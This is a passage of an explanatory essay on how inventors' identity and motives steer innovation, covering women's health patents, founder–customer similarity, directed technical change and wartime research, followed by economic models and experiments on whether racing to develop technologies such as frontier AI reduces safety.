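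Removing one developer is also different from removing earlier work that several developers relied on. OpenAI's models and the Buckmaster–Alpöge team both relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. If one team had been absent, a breakthrough of this kind might have come a little later, but without Córdoba both might have been stuck.

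## Do the identity and motives of inventors change what they invent?

When leading life scientists died, newcomers soon moved into their fields but did different research. Replacing an inventor may therefore change what people invent next, even if it hardly changes how much they invent. Economists use "the direction of innovation" to mean the problems and designs that inventive effort goes to, rather than the amount of effort. The direction might depend on inventors' identity, because people with different lives notice different problems, and on their motives, including what customers and funders will pay for.

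Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2023), in *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, give the example of Josephine Cochrane, an American who patented a dishwashing machine in 1886 because she wanted to protect her fine china without washing it by hand. Stories like this can't show how much identity usually matters, because there is no record of the people who had similar problems and invented nothing.

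### Who invents for women?

The business professor Rembrand Koning and his colleagues John-Paul Ferguson and Sampsa Samila analysed 441,504 American medical patents from 1976 to 2010 in a 2021 paper in Science. Koning writes in The Conversation that they ran each patent's title, abstract and opening summary through the Medical Text Indexer, software from the US National Library of Medicine that labels texts by subject. Two of its labels are "Female" and "Male", for work on the organs, diseases or bodily processes of one sex. All-female teams of inventors were 35 per cent more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health, according to IESE's *Patently underrepresented* (2021).

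In an earlier draft, *Female Inventors and Inventions*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2019) tried to rule out other explanations by comparing patents from the same year, in the same broad category (such as drugs or surgical instruments) and with the same size of team. Team size matters because a big team is more likely to include a woman whatever it works on. Patents with at least one female inventor were 2.5 percentage points more likely to get the "Female" label, which 12.8 per cent of patents had. They were only 0.4 points more likely to get the "Male" label, so women weren't simply doing more research on all sex-specific conditions.

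Most of the difference came from what women chose to do within a field. For example, they might work on the form of diabetes that occurs in pregnancy. When the researchers compared patents on the same narrow condition, about two-thirds of the difference remained. They used 1,571 categories, fine enough to separate two kinds of irregular heartbeat, atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter. They made this comparison because women might also have gone into fields such as gynaecology while men moved out, which would have left the overall mix of inventions unchanged.

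Women's role on the team also mattered. Teams with a woman as lead inventor were 27 per cent more likely than all-male teams to produce a patent with the "Female" label, and teams with women only in other positions were 14 per cent more likely. For women who invented alone, the figure was nearly 40 per cent.

Koning estimates that if men and women had been equally represented, there would have been about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12 per cent. A simple calculation gives the same percentage. The World Economic Forum's *A lack of female scientists means fewer medical treatments for women* (2022) counts 373,774 patents by male teams and 56,286 by female teams, so female teams had about 13 per cent of the patents. If male teams produce 100 female-focused patents per thousand and female teams produce 135, the average is about 104.6 per thousand. If each sex filed half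 the patents, the average would be 117.5, which is 12 per cent higher.

This calculation assumes that the additional women would have the same interests as existing women inventors, and that men wouldn't respond by working on something else. It also shows that a sizeable difference between people can have a fairly modest effect on the total. Women's share of patents would have to almost quadruple to produce 12 per cent more female-focused inventions.

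In their 2019 draft, Koning and colleagues attribute nearly half of the increase in female-focused patents since the 1970s to the growing number of women inventors, but this seems too high. They multiplied a rise of about 25 percentage points in women's participation by an elasticity of 0.076, but an elasticity applies to proportional changes, not percentage points. The share of patents with a woman on the team roughly tripled, from 12 to 35 per cent. At that elasticity, this would raise the share of female-focused patents by about 8 per cent, from 9.5 per cent to just over 10, whereas the share actually rose by about four percentage points.

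So other things must have changed too. Men paid more attention to women's health than before, and Einiö and colleagues note that science funders increasingly promoted research on it. In three of the five years from 2006 to 2010, American inventors got more patents focused on women than on men, although women still led only a small minority of teams. Funders can apparently draw attention to some of the needs that a narrow group of inventors would otherwise miss.

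Koning and colleagues say they can't make direct causal claims, because women weren't randomly assigned to laboratories. They tried to control for demand by counting surgical patents on the same disease, a field few women had entered. If women were only following a growing market for women's medicine, those patents should have grown too. Controlling for the number of surgical patents barely changed the link between women inventors and female-focused drugs.

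### Founders, customers and classmates

Medicine is a favourable place to look for effects of identity, because male and female bodies differ. Einiö and colleagues looked at a much wider range of products, and the American Economic Review accepted a later version of their paper in October 2025. Einiö and colleagues find that innovators' customers tend to resemble them in sex, social class and age, both within narrow types of product and across industries. The 2023 draft gives the following differences:

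| Innovators compared | Difference in their customers |
|---|---|
| Phone apps: all-female against all-male founders | Women's share of use 9.2 percentage points higher (average 54%) |
| Packaged goods: all-female against all-male founders | Share of sales to female-headed households 4.7 points higher (average about 25%) |
| Packaged goods: all-female against all-male patent inventors | The same share 2.7 points higher |
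| Packaged goods: founders ten years older | Customers about 1.4 years older |
| US entrepreneurs from the richest against the poorest fifth of families | Share of sales to high-income households about 4% higher |

The app figures cover 3,380 apps from start-ups with venture capital, and the difference is about as large among apps of the same kind, such as photography or games. The evidence on class is more limited. The American data cover only 275 entrepreneurs and compare whole industries instead of products. In Finland, where researchers had tax records for nearly 100,000 entrepreneurs and their parents, most of the association with parental income disappeared when they excluded farming.

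In packaged goods, who buys a product is more closely associated with the sex of the company's founders than with the sex of its patent inventors. Einiö and colleagues suggest this is because founders set a company's aims and inventors carry them out. Koning's findings on lead inventors fit this explanation.

The reason for this may be financial, since a founder who knows a group of customers well can probably make more money by selling to them. *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025) tests whether social experience has an effect of its own. It compares the kinds of business later run by Finnish students who started the same course at the same school in different years. Students choose their school and course, but they can't easily choose whether the course will attract a few more women that year than the year before, so these differences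 between classes are due to chance.

In the 2023 version of this analysis, which covers 51,186 students who became entrepreneurs, men whose classes had 34 percentage points more women later worked in industries where women's share of sales was 0.64 percentage points higher. There was no clear effect on women. Students from richer families who had studied with poorer classmates were more likely to start businesses selling necessities. Neither these men nor these richer students earned more as a result, so tips from classmates about easy profits probably don't explain their choice of markets. A seminar announcement (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2022) describes similar results from an earlier draft that used the assignment of military conscripts to dormitories.

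The effect of classmates is small, and a 34-point difference is far larger than the study could usually observe. Classes on the same course typically differed by about 7 points from year to year, equivalent to replacing one man with a woman in a class of 15. Still, differences in college classmates explain about a quarter of the association between innovators' sex and their customers' sex, according to an estimate in the companion paper.

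The causal evidence is also less about invention than the titles suggest. The Finnish study counts anyone who lives entirely off their own business as an entrepreneur, and a person can open a restaurant or an accountancy firm without inventing anything. The study shows that the people someone has known affect which market they enter, but not whether those people also affect which of two reactor designs an engineer prefers.

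### Where research pays

Inventors who don't care which technology wins can still all work on the same one, because it pays. Economists call the study of such incentives directed technical change. Hémous (2024), in *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*, sets out a model of it that he developed with Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Leonardo Bursztyn. Scientists choose between improving a clean technology and a dirty one, and go wherever they expect the larger profit. Three things determine the comparison:

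profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = relative price effect × relative market size × relative level of knowledge.

An improvement is worth more if the product sells at a higher price or to more people. It is also worth more if the technology is already advanced, because a 10 per cent improvement to a good engine saves more than the same improvement to a poor one. But the product of a backward technology is scarce and therefore expensive, which can make improving that technology more valuable. Which effect is stronger depends on how readily customers will switch between the two products.

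Let A_c and A_d be the levels of the clean and dirty technologies. If research is equally likely to succeed in both, and we ignore the small effect of the current year's progress, the whole expression reduces to

profit ratio = (A_c / A_d)ᵏ, where k = (1 − α)(ε − 1).

Here α is the share of machines in production costs and ε measures how easily customers substitute one product for the other. If α is one-third and ε is 4, then k is 2. If the clean technology is half as advanced as the dirty one, the ratio is ¼, and dirty research pays four times as well as clean research. Everybody therefore works on the dirty technology, which advances it further. If it improves by 2 per cent a year, dirty research will pay about six times as well as clean research after ten years.

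This is the process Arthur described, with inventors in place of customers. A government that wants scientists to switch has to multiply the return on clean research by four today, or by six if it waits a decade. The subsidy can end once the clean technology catches up, because the same incentives then favour clean research.

The result reverses if the two products are complements, meaning people need both. Then ε is less than 1, k is negative, and research on the less advanced technology is more profitable. Hémous gives the example of energy and industry's other inputs. An oil shock makes energy scarce, so inventors look for ways to save it. An early lead in research therefore perpetuates itself only when the technologies can replace each other, as petrol and electric cars can.

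Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and two co-authors (2012) tested the model on car makers in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change*. They counted only inventions patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States, which excludes most worthless patents. The sample had 6,419 clean patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 dirty ones, for internal combustion engines. The patents belonged to 3,423 companies and individuals.

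Fuel prices affect some car makers more than others. A rise in Japanese fuel tax, for example, matters more to a firm that sells mostly in Japan. The researchers estimated where each firm expected to sell from the countries where it had taken out patents before 1986, and used this to calculate an average fuel price for each firm. They then examined how each firm's patenting between 1986 and 2005 responded to that price.

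A 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. The size of the response depends on the statistical method. One alternative gave a much larger fall in dirty patents and a smaller, statistically insignificant rise in clean ones. Both methods showed changes in the same direction, and the version Aghion and colleagues published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2016 has the same main conclusions.

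They also found that firms tended to keep inventing the kind of technology they had invented before. By their estimates, a firm with twice as many past dirty patents as an otherwise similar firm would file about 47 per cent more new dirty patents, but only 10 per cent more clean ones. The location of a firm's inventors also mattered. A firm whose inventors worked in countries with 10 per cent more clean patents produced 2.7 per cent more clean patents itself, while one whose inventors worked in countries with 10 per cent more dirty patents produced 1.7 per cent fewer clean ones.

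This is good evidence that past research affects what firms do next, but not that car makers were locked in. A firm with twice the patents files only 47 per cent more, so this effect alone would let its lead shrink. When the researchers projected the trends forward with fuel prices at their 2005 level, clean knowledge still overtook dirty knowledge, though not until well after 2030. A permanent 40 per cent rise in fuel prices brought the date forward to 2020. In Page's terms, the early lead in dirty research affected the route and the timing but perhaps not the destination, though a delay of decades is still bad for the climate.

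Governments can also change incentives without taxing fuel. Hémous cites Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre's study of the European Union's carbon market, which applies only to plants above a certain size. They compared regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and found that the scheme had increased green innovation by 10 per cent.

An intermediate technology that helps now can also delay a better one by drawing research away from it. American shale gas produces less carbon dioxide than the coal it replaced, but it made fossil fuel research more profitable. In a model of the American electricity sector that Hémous built with Acemoglu, Aghion and Lint Barrage, the gas boom diverts innovation from renewable energy.

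### Who pays, and how long they can wait

Profit depends on time as well as price. A drug company usually patents a compound soon after discovering it, and the patent runs for 20 years from the application, however long approval takes. If the company files just as clinical trials begin, three years of trials leave it 17 years of protected sales, but 12 years of trials leave it only eight, unless it gets an extension.

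*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examined whether this discourages companies from developing some cancer drugs. American regulators usually want evidence that a drug helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly in patients with advanced cancer, because many would otherwise die soon. In early-stage cancer it may take ten years or more.

Companies and other funders run more trials on the deadlier cancers. According to The Journalist's Resource, around 12,000 trials involved patients whose cancer had spread, a group with a five-year survival rate of about 10 per cent. Just over 6,000 involved patients whose cancer was still localised, whose survival rate is 70 per cent. But the difference could have innocent explanations. Dying patients may want new drugs more urgently, or early cancers may offer fewer scientific opportunities.

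Budish and colleagues used blood cancers to separate these explanations. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), trials for leukaemias and lymphomas routinely measure patients' white blood cell counts, which predict survival. A trial on a less deadly leukaemia therefore need not take longer than one on a deadlier kind. If long trials are what discourages companies, the less deadly blood cancers should have benefited more from new drugs than other cancers with similar survival rates.

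Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, but among other cancers it improved mainly for the deadliest. The ASCO Post reports that, by the researchers' estimate, people diagnosed in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because of drugs that were never developed.

The estimate assumes that, with equally quick trials, other cancers would have responded to research as well as blood cancers did, but biological differences might have prevented that. The data are also disputed. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* points out that the trial registry Budish and colleagues used is not a random sample of cancer trials. This weakens the comparison of 12,000 trials with 6,000, but it matters less for the comparison of blood cancers with others, because that difference also appears in patients'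 survival.

Fixed patent terms are only one possible reason companies neglect long projects. Managers may also care too little about distant profits, which a longer patent would not change. A funder with other motives can avoid both problems. Medical Xpress (2015) quotes Heidi Williams, one of the researchers, as saying that public funders are more willing than companies to pay for long projects. Which drugs exist therefore depends partly on who funded the research, even when scientists would have worked on either long or short projects.

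War gives governments an unusually strong motive to fund research and makes them less concerned than usual about whether it will be profitable. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $536 million. It chose projects for their military use, and these included work on radar, electronics and treatments for malaria.

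In *America, Jump-Started*, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023) traced the patents that came out of these contracts to study what happened after the funding ended. They compared clusters, each a single field of technology in one county, that had received more wartime research with those that had received less. The better-funded clusters pulled ahead in patenting after the war, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. These places also gained more high-technology companies and jobs. American invention as a whole shifted towards the fields that the wartime office had supported.

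The office gave contracts to places that were already good at the relevant science, so some of them might have pulled ahead anyway. The Cold War also kept up military demand for electronics. Gross and Sampat think the growth sustained itself because researchers and companies settled near one another and built on earlier work. If so, a few years of spending for military reasons influenced what civilian inventors did a generation later, even though many of them had never worked for the office.

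### Machine tools and the factory floor

Patent counts can show that inventors moved from one field to another, but seldom why they chose one design over another. Finding their reasons requires documents, and the best-known attempt to use them is the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), which examines how American engineers automated machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts.

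There were two main ways to automate machine tools in the late 1940s. In record-playback, which General Electric developed, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape. The machine then played back the tape to make copies. In numerical control, a programmer calculated the movements from a drawing and put them on tape as numbers, so nobody had to make the part by hand first. The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which demonstrated a working milling machine in 1952. The Air Force later bought more than a hundred such machines for its contractors' factories. Record-playback never got comparable support and hardly spread.

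Noble argues that the machine's buyers and designers liked numerical control partly because of its effect on the workforce. With record-playback, the program still came from the machinist's skill. Numerical control moved programming to an office where managers could supervise it, which appealed to them after the big strikes of the 1940s. Engineers preferred it too, in Noble's view, because they trusted mathematics more than they trusted machinists. If Noble is right, people with different motives would have developed a different and perhaps equally good technology.

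A less political explanation is cost and precision. Aircraft designers wanted parts with complicated curved surfaces, which they described mathematically. Even a very good machinist would have struggled to cut these by hand, and a recording preserved the machinist's mistakes as well as the skill. If the designer changed one dimension, a machinist might have to make the part again for a new recording, whereas a programmer could change the numbers. A manager with no interest in weakening a union could have preferred numerical control for any of these reasons.

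This criticism applies well to aircraft parts but less well to ordinary machine shops, most of which made simpler things. Early numerical control was expensive and hard to program. Record-playback might have suited many of these shops, but nobody spent enough on it to find out. Noble shows persuasively that managers wanted more control, but this doesn't prove that the desire for control decided what they bought. In practice, factories still needed skilled people beside the machines to correct programs and prevent expensive accidents.

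The part of the argument about the Air Force needs the fewest assumptions. The Air Force had unusual requirements and a large budget, and it paid to develop the design that met them, much as the US Navy did with compact reactors. Civilian manufacturers then had a choice between a well-developed design and a neglected one. This could have happened even if nobody involved had considered trade unions.

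Numerical control would probably have arrived without the Air Force, though later. By the 1970s, small computers were cheap enough to build into the machines, and some models let machinists write or edit programs on the factory floor. So the early choice of numerical control didn't permanently determine who would control the work, which was what Noble cared about most.

### Technologies with only a few developers

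Most of these results are averages over thousands of people or firms. Even the ten largest owners of clean car patents held only 36 per cent of them. Nuclear weapons, the first reactors and the most advanced AI systems have had far fewer developers, and averages are a poor guide to what happens when there are only one or two.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who might develop a technology would choose design A and the rest would choose B. If a thousand of them work independently, A's share will nearly always be between 57 and 63 per cent, and replacing any one of them barely changes that share. If there are three developers, there is a 35 per cent chance that most of them choose B. If there is only one, the chance of B is 40 per cent, and that person's preference decides the result. A characteristic that only slightly shifts the average preference can therefore be decisive when few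 people are making the choice.

Identity doesn't always matter more when there are few developers. The calculation assumes that developers choose freely and independently, but the builders of a major technology often share a customer and the same scientific knowledge. If the customer's requirements rule out B, as a submarine's hull ruled out bulky reactors, it doesn't matter how many engineers would have liked to build it.

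The findings on motives probably apply to other industries better than those on identity. Car makers respond to fuel prices because millions of drivers do, but a government that is the only customer can redirect research much more directly by writing a contract, as happened with wartime research and machine tools. The car patents also suggest that developers will continue with what they already know, though that effect could be much stronger or weaker in an industry with three firms instead of three thousand patent holders.

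The identity studies measure whom a product is for, not how carefully people developed it or how much risk they accepted, so they provide little evidence about whether different founders of AI companies would have built safer systems. Their most useful finding for such cases is that leaders have more influence than the people who work for them.

But leaders aren't chosen at random either. Koning and colleagues note that organisations which have long favoured men may promote the women who share, or at least don't dispute, the prevailing attitudes. Investors and governments can also favour people who share their attitudes when they decide whose project to fund. So a founder's convictions may greatly influence the technology, but another founder chosen by the same backers might have had fairly similar convictions.

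## Does racing to be first make a technology less safe?

A founder who intends to be careful may still cut corners on safety if a rival is close behind. In a technology race, the first to develop a technology gains a large advantage, and each month of testing gives rivals more time to get there first. Economists have modeled this trade-off between speed and safety, and a few studies have examined how people behave when they face it.

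### A leader and a runner-up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out one of the earliest models of how racing affects safety. The paper is about AI, but its model applies to any dangerous technology with a big prize for coming first.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

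A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's technology works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − D to the runner-up. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The runner-up stays behind if

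s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e if its lead, D, is smaller than e, and full safety otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it stayed behind.

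The lead depends on timing and ability, and enmity depends on motive. Doubling the lead has the same effect on safety as halving enmity, so a race can be safe because one team is far ahead or because the others don't much mind losing. Every team in the model has the same enmity, but only the runner-up's affects safety. The leader's has no effect because the leader would rather win than let a less careful team win, however it feels about that team. A well-meaning leader with a hostile rival close behind therefore takes as many risks as a hostile leader would.

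### More teams and more information

Teams may not know how far ahead they are, or even how capable they are themselves. Armstrong and colleagues work out what happens in each case, assuming that a team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. When μ is large, skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. If μ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
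|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has a 1/n chance of winning against n − 1 equally careful rivals. If it reduces its safety s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But it also adds x to the chance of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by x/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). With more teams, each is less likely to have won anyway, so it loses less by reducing its safety.

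When teams know every team's capability, adding teams increases the risk by making the race closer. With μ at 2, the average capability gap between the top two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

One exception is that adding teams can slightly reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. The finding that information is dangerous also depends on each team choosing its safety level once, without being able to respond to the others.

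### Rushed protein structures

The model assumes that people will give up safety for speed, so it can't show that they do. Testing this requires a field in which many people race and someone measures the quality of their work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, use the database of protein structures in which they had also counted races. The database scores every structure on how well the scientists' three-dimensional model fits their experimental data, which measures the quality of the work regardless of its importance.

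Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, by predicting its citations from facts such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. Nearly 10 per cent of the promising proteins were in a race, compared with about 6 per cent of the unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising ones two and a half months sooner, on a stage of the work that typically took 1.8 years, but the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

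The estimated gap in quality shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein controlled for the protein's size and complexity, so it doesn't arise mainly because promising proteins are harder to solve. The gap was still about half a standard deviation when they compared structures from the same lead scientist, so it isn't just a result of careless scientists choosing the most exciting targets.

Hill and Stein's best comparison is with structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins. These groups have less reason to hurry, since they publish papers on about a fifth of their structures, while other scientists publish on more than four-fifths. Both groups did equally good work on unpromising proteins. Quality fell in both as proteins became more promising, but it fell by 0.4 standard deviations more among the scientists competing to publish.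 Hill and Stein regard this as a conservative estimate of the effect of competition, because the structural-genomics groups may also have cared a little about being first.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined working on a project. Some were told that another team was very probably doing the same work, and the others that probably nobody was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17. Their score on an index of planned quality checks was only 3.4 per cent lower, though they cut back more on repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Scientists may not like admitting that they would skip checks, and only about one in ten of those invited completed the survey. But if their answers are accurate, scientists in a race save most of the time by means other than skipping checks, perhaps by putting other projects aside. More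 than 8,000 researchers, most of them in other sciences, gave broadly similar answers.

The loss of quality matters for drug design. Designing a drug to fit a protein usually requires a structure with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and about 35 per cent of the structures from competing laboratories fall short. Later teams recovered around three-quarters of the lost quality, but the best version of a structure appeared on average 4.1 years after the original. Improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again.

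Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971. The upper figure includes every repeated structure, even those no better than the original, at $160,000 each. If only the repeats that improved quality are counted, at their preferred figure of $120,000 each, the total is about $2.5 billion. Even this probably overstates the cost of racing, because scientists would have repeated some of the work anyway as their equipment improved.

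These results are good evidence that competition makes people hurry and do worse work, but weaker evidence about safety. A poor protein structure rarely hurts the scientist who produced it, and somebody else can replace it. People might behave differently if carelessness could make them lose the prize.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave people a personal reason to be careful. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person representing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points in each round:

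| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each. Winners, but not losers, then risked losing everything they had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

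Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that those who preferred riskier gambles would choose Unsafe at a different rate from others. The data supported neither prediction.

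The size of the prize may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that player's chance of losing everything is only 10 per cent, so they expect about 99 points. With a maximum of 10 per cent, choosing Unsafe was hardly reckless, since two players who always did so would expect 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

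The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was barely significant in one version of their statistical model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

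A rival's behaviour was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as when the rival had chosen Safe. The link was weaker in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout. It is still plausible that people in a race copy each other, which can spread caution as well as recklessness.

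Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people less careful. The game also left out much of the danger of real races, because a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an accident with a powerful technology could hurt competitors and bystanders. It had no customers or regulators, and players had no reputation to protect because they would never meet again.

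### When a disaster hurts everyone

If a disaster would destroy a whole industry, each company has some reason to slow down, but it bears only part of the harm its recklessness causes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem alongside competition for a commercial prize. In the model, N AI companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, and arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize.

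Let V be the risk that the industry avoids if every company takes one more month. A company that slows down alone removes only V/N of the risk. In return it gives up

r + κπ(N − 1)/N,

where r is the ordinary cost of waiting a month for its profits, π is the prize's share of everything the companies could earn, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile for one company only if

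V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1).

If all the companies slow down together, none loses ground to a rival, and a month's delay is worthwhile whenever V ≥ r. Gan uses three companies, an r of 0.25 per cent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one-half. With these values, a racing company will accept a month's delay only if it removes at least 8.25 percentage points of risk (strictly, of cumulative hazard), but the delay is worthwhile for the industry if it removes at least 0.25 points.

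Gan applies the model to the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
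| Three companies at the best common pace | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the three racing companies would match it. The model shows how much could depend on competition if that scenario were right, but its figures aren't forecasts.

The prize for speed and the shared risk make each other worse. Removing the prize cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that a common pace would achieve. If each company first has to take account of all the risk its own research creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent with the prize still in place, and the prize then accounts for only 39 per cent of the difference between racing and a common pace.

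Racing can also cancel part of the benefit of better safety research. Gan considers a case in which companies learn 25 per cent more from this research. If they kept developing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But racing companies speed up when development becomes less dangerous, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

However, slower development isn't automatically safer. In Gan's model, it helps because people learn more about safety over time. If they learned nothing, going slowly would only mean spending more months with each dangerous system, and neither a racing company nor the industry as a whole would want to slow down.

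In Gan's model, each new competitor brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead consider companies that must divide their resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) When a fixed amount of resources is spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause disaster if it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though each expects to lose from developing AGI. Giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

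Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, points out that standard investment theory predicts delay when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Waiting is normally valuable because investors can learn more before they commit, but in a race a rival may take the opportunity first.

### When rivals have reasons to be careful

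Shared danger can also restrain firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. A safety threshold, which could represent research on controlling AI, rises at rate g, while the firms' top speed is 1. If the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits.

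If both firms race from an equal start, their profits grow at α − β. If both stay level with the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. In the simplest case, where the risk above the threshold is a constant λ, holding back is better for both firms if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

For example, suppose racing makes profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A 5 per cent annual risk of disaster is then enough to make holding back better for the two firms jointly.

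Each firm may still be tempted to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, both racing and holding back are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, only holding back is stable, because a firm that got ahead would rather pause than increase the danger to itself. Self-interest can therefore slow a race if the danger is great enough. But both firms in the model know how great the danger is, while real companies disagree about it, and the least worried company will tend to determine how fast the others move.

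Information about rivals helps firms sustain restraint here, the opposite of the effect that Armstrong and colleagues found. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In a companion model from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't start again. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Knowing how capable a rival is may be harmful in a race where everyone chooses once, but seeing what the rival does allows firms to reward restraint.

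Legal liability gives firms another reason to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh note that racing would be less likely if firms bore some of the losses that a disaster caused to society. A small change to the Armstrong model shows that the effect could be large. If a team that causes a disaster also has to pay damages of 1, as much as a success is worth, then with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The runner-up could now overtake only with a safety level below 0.5, which would make it more likely to lose 1 than to gain 1, so it stays behind. Much of the benefit comes from discouraging the runner-up from taking risks, which lets the leader take more care.

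However, a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough disaster there may be nobody left to sue. Liability is therefore likely to do more to prevent ordinary accidents than catastrophes.

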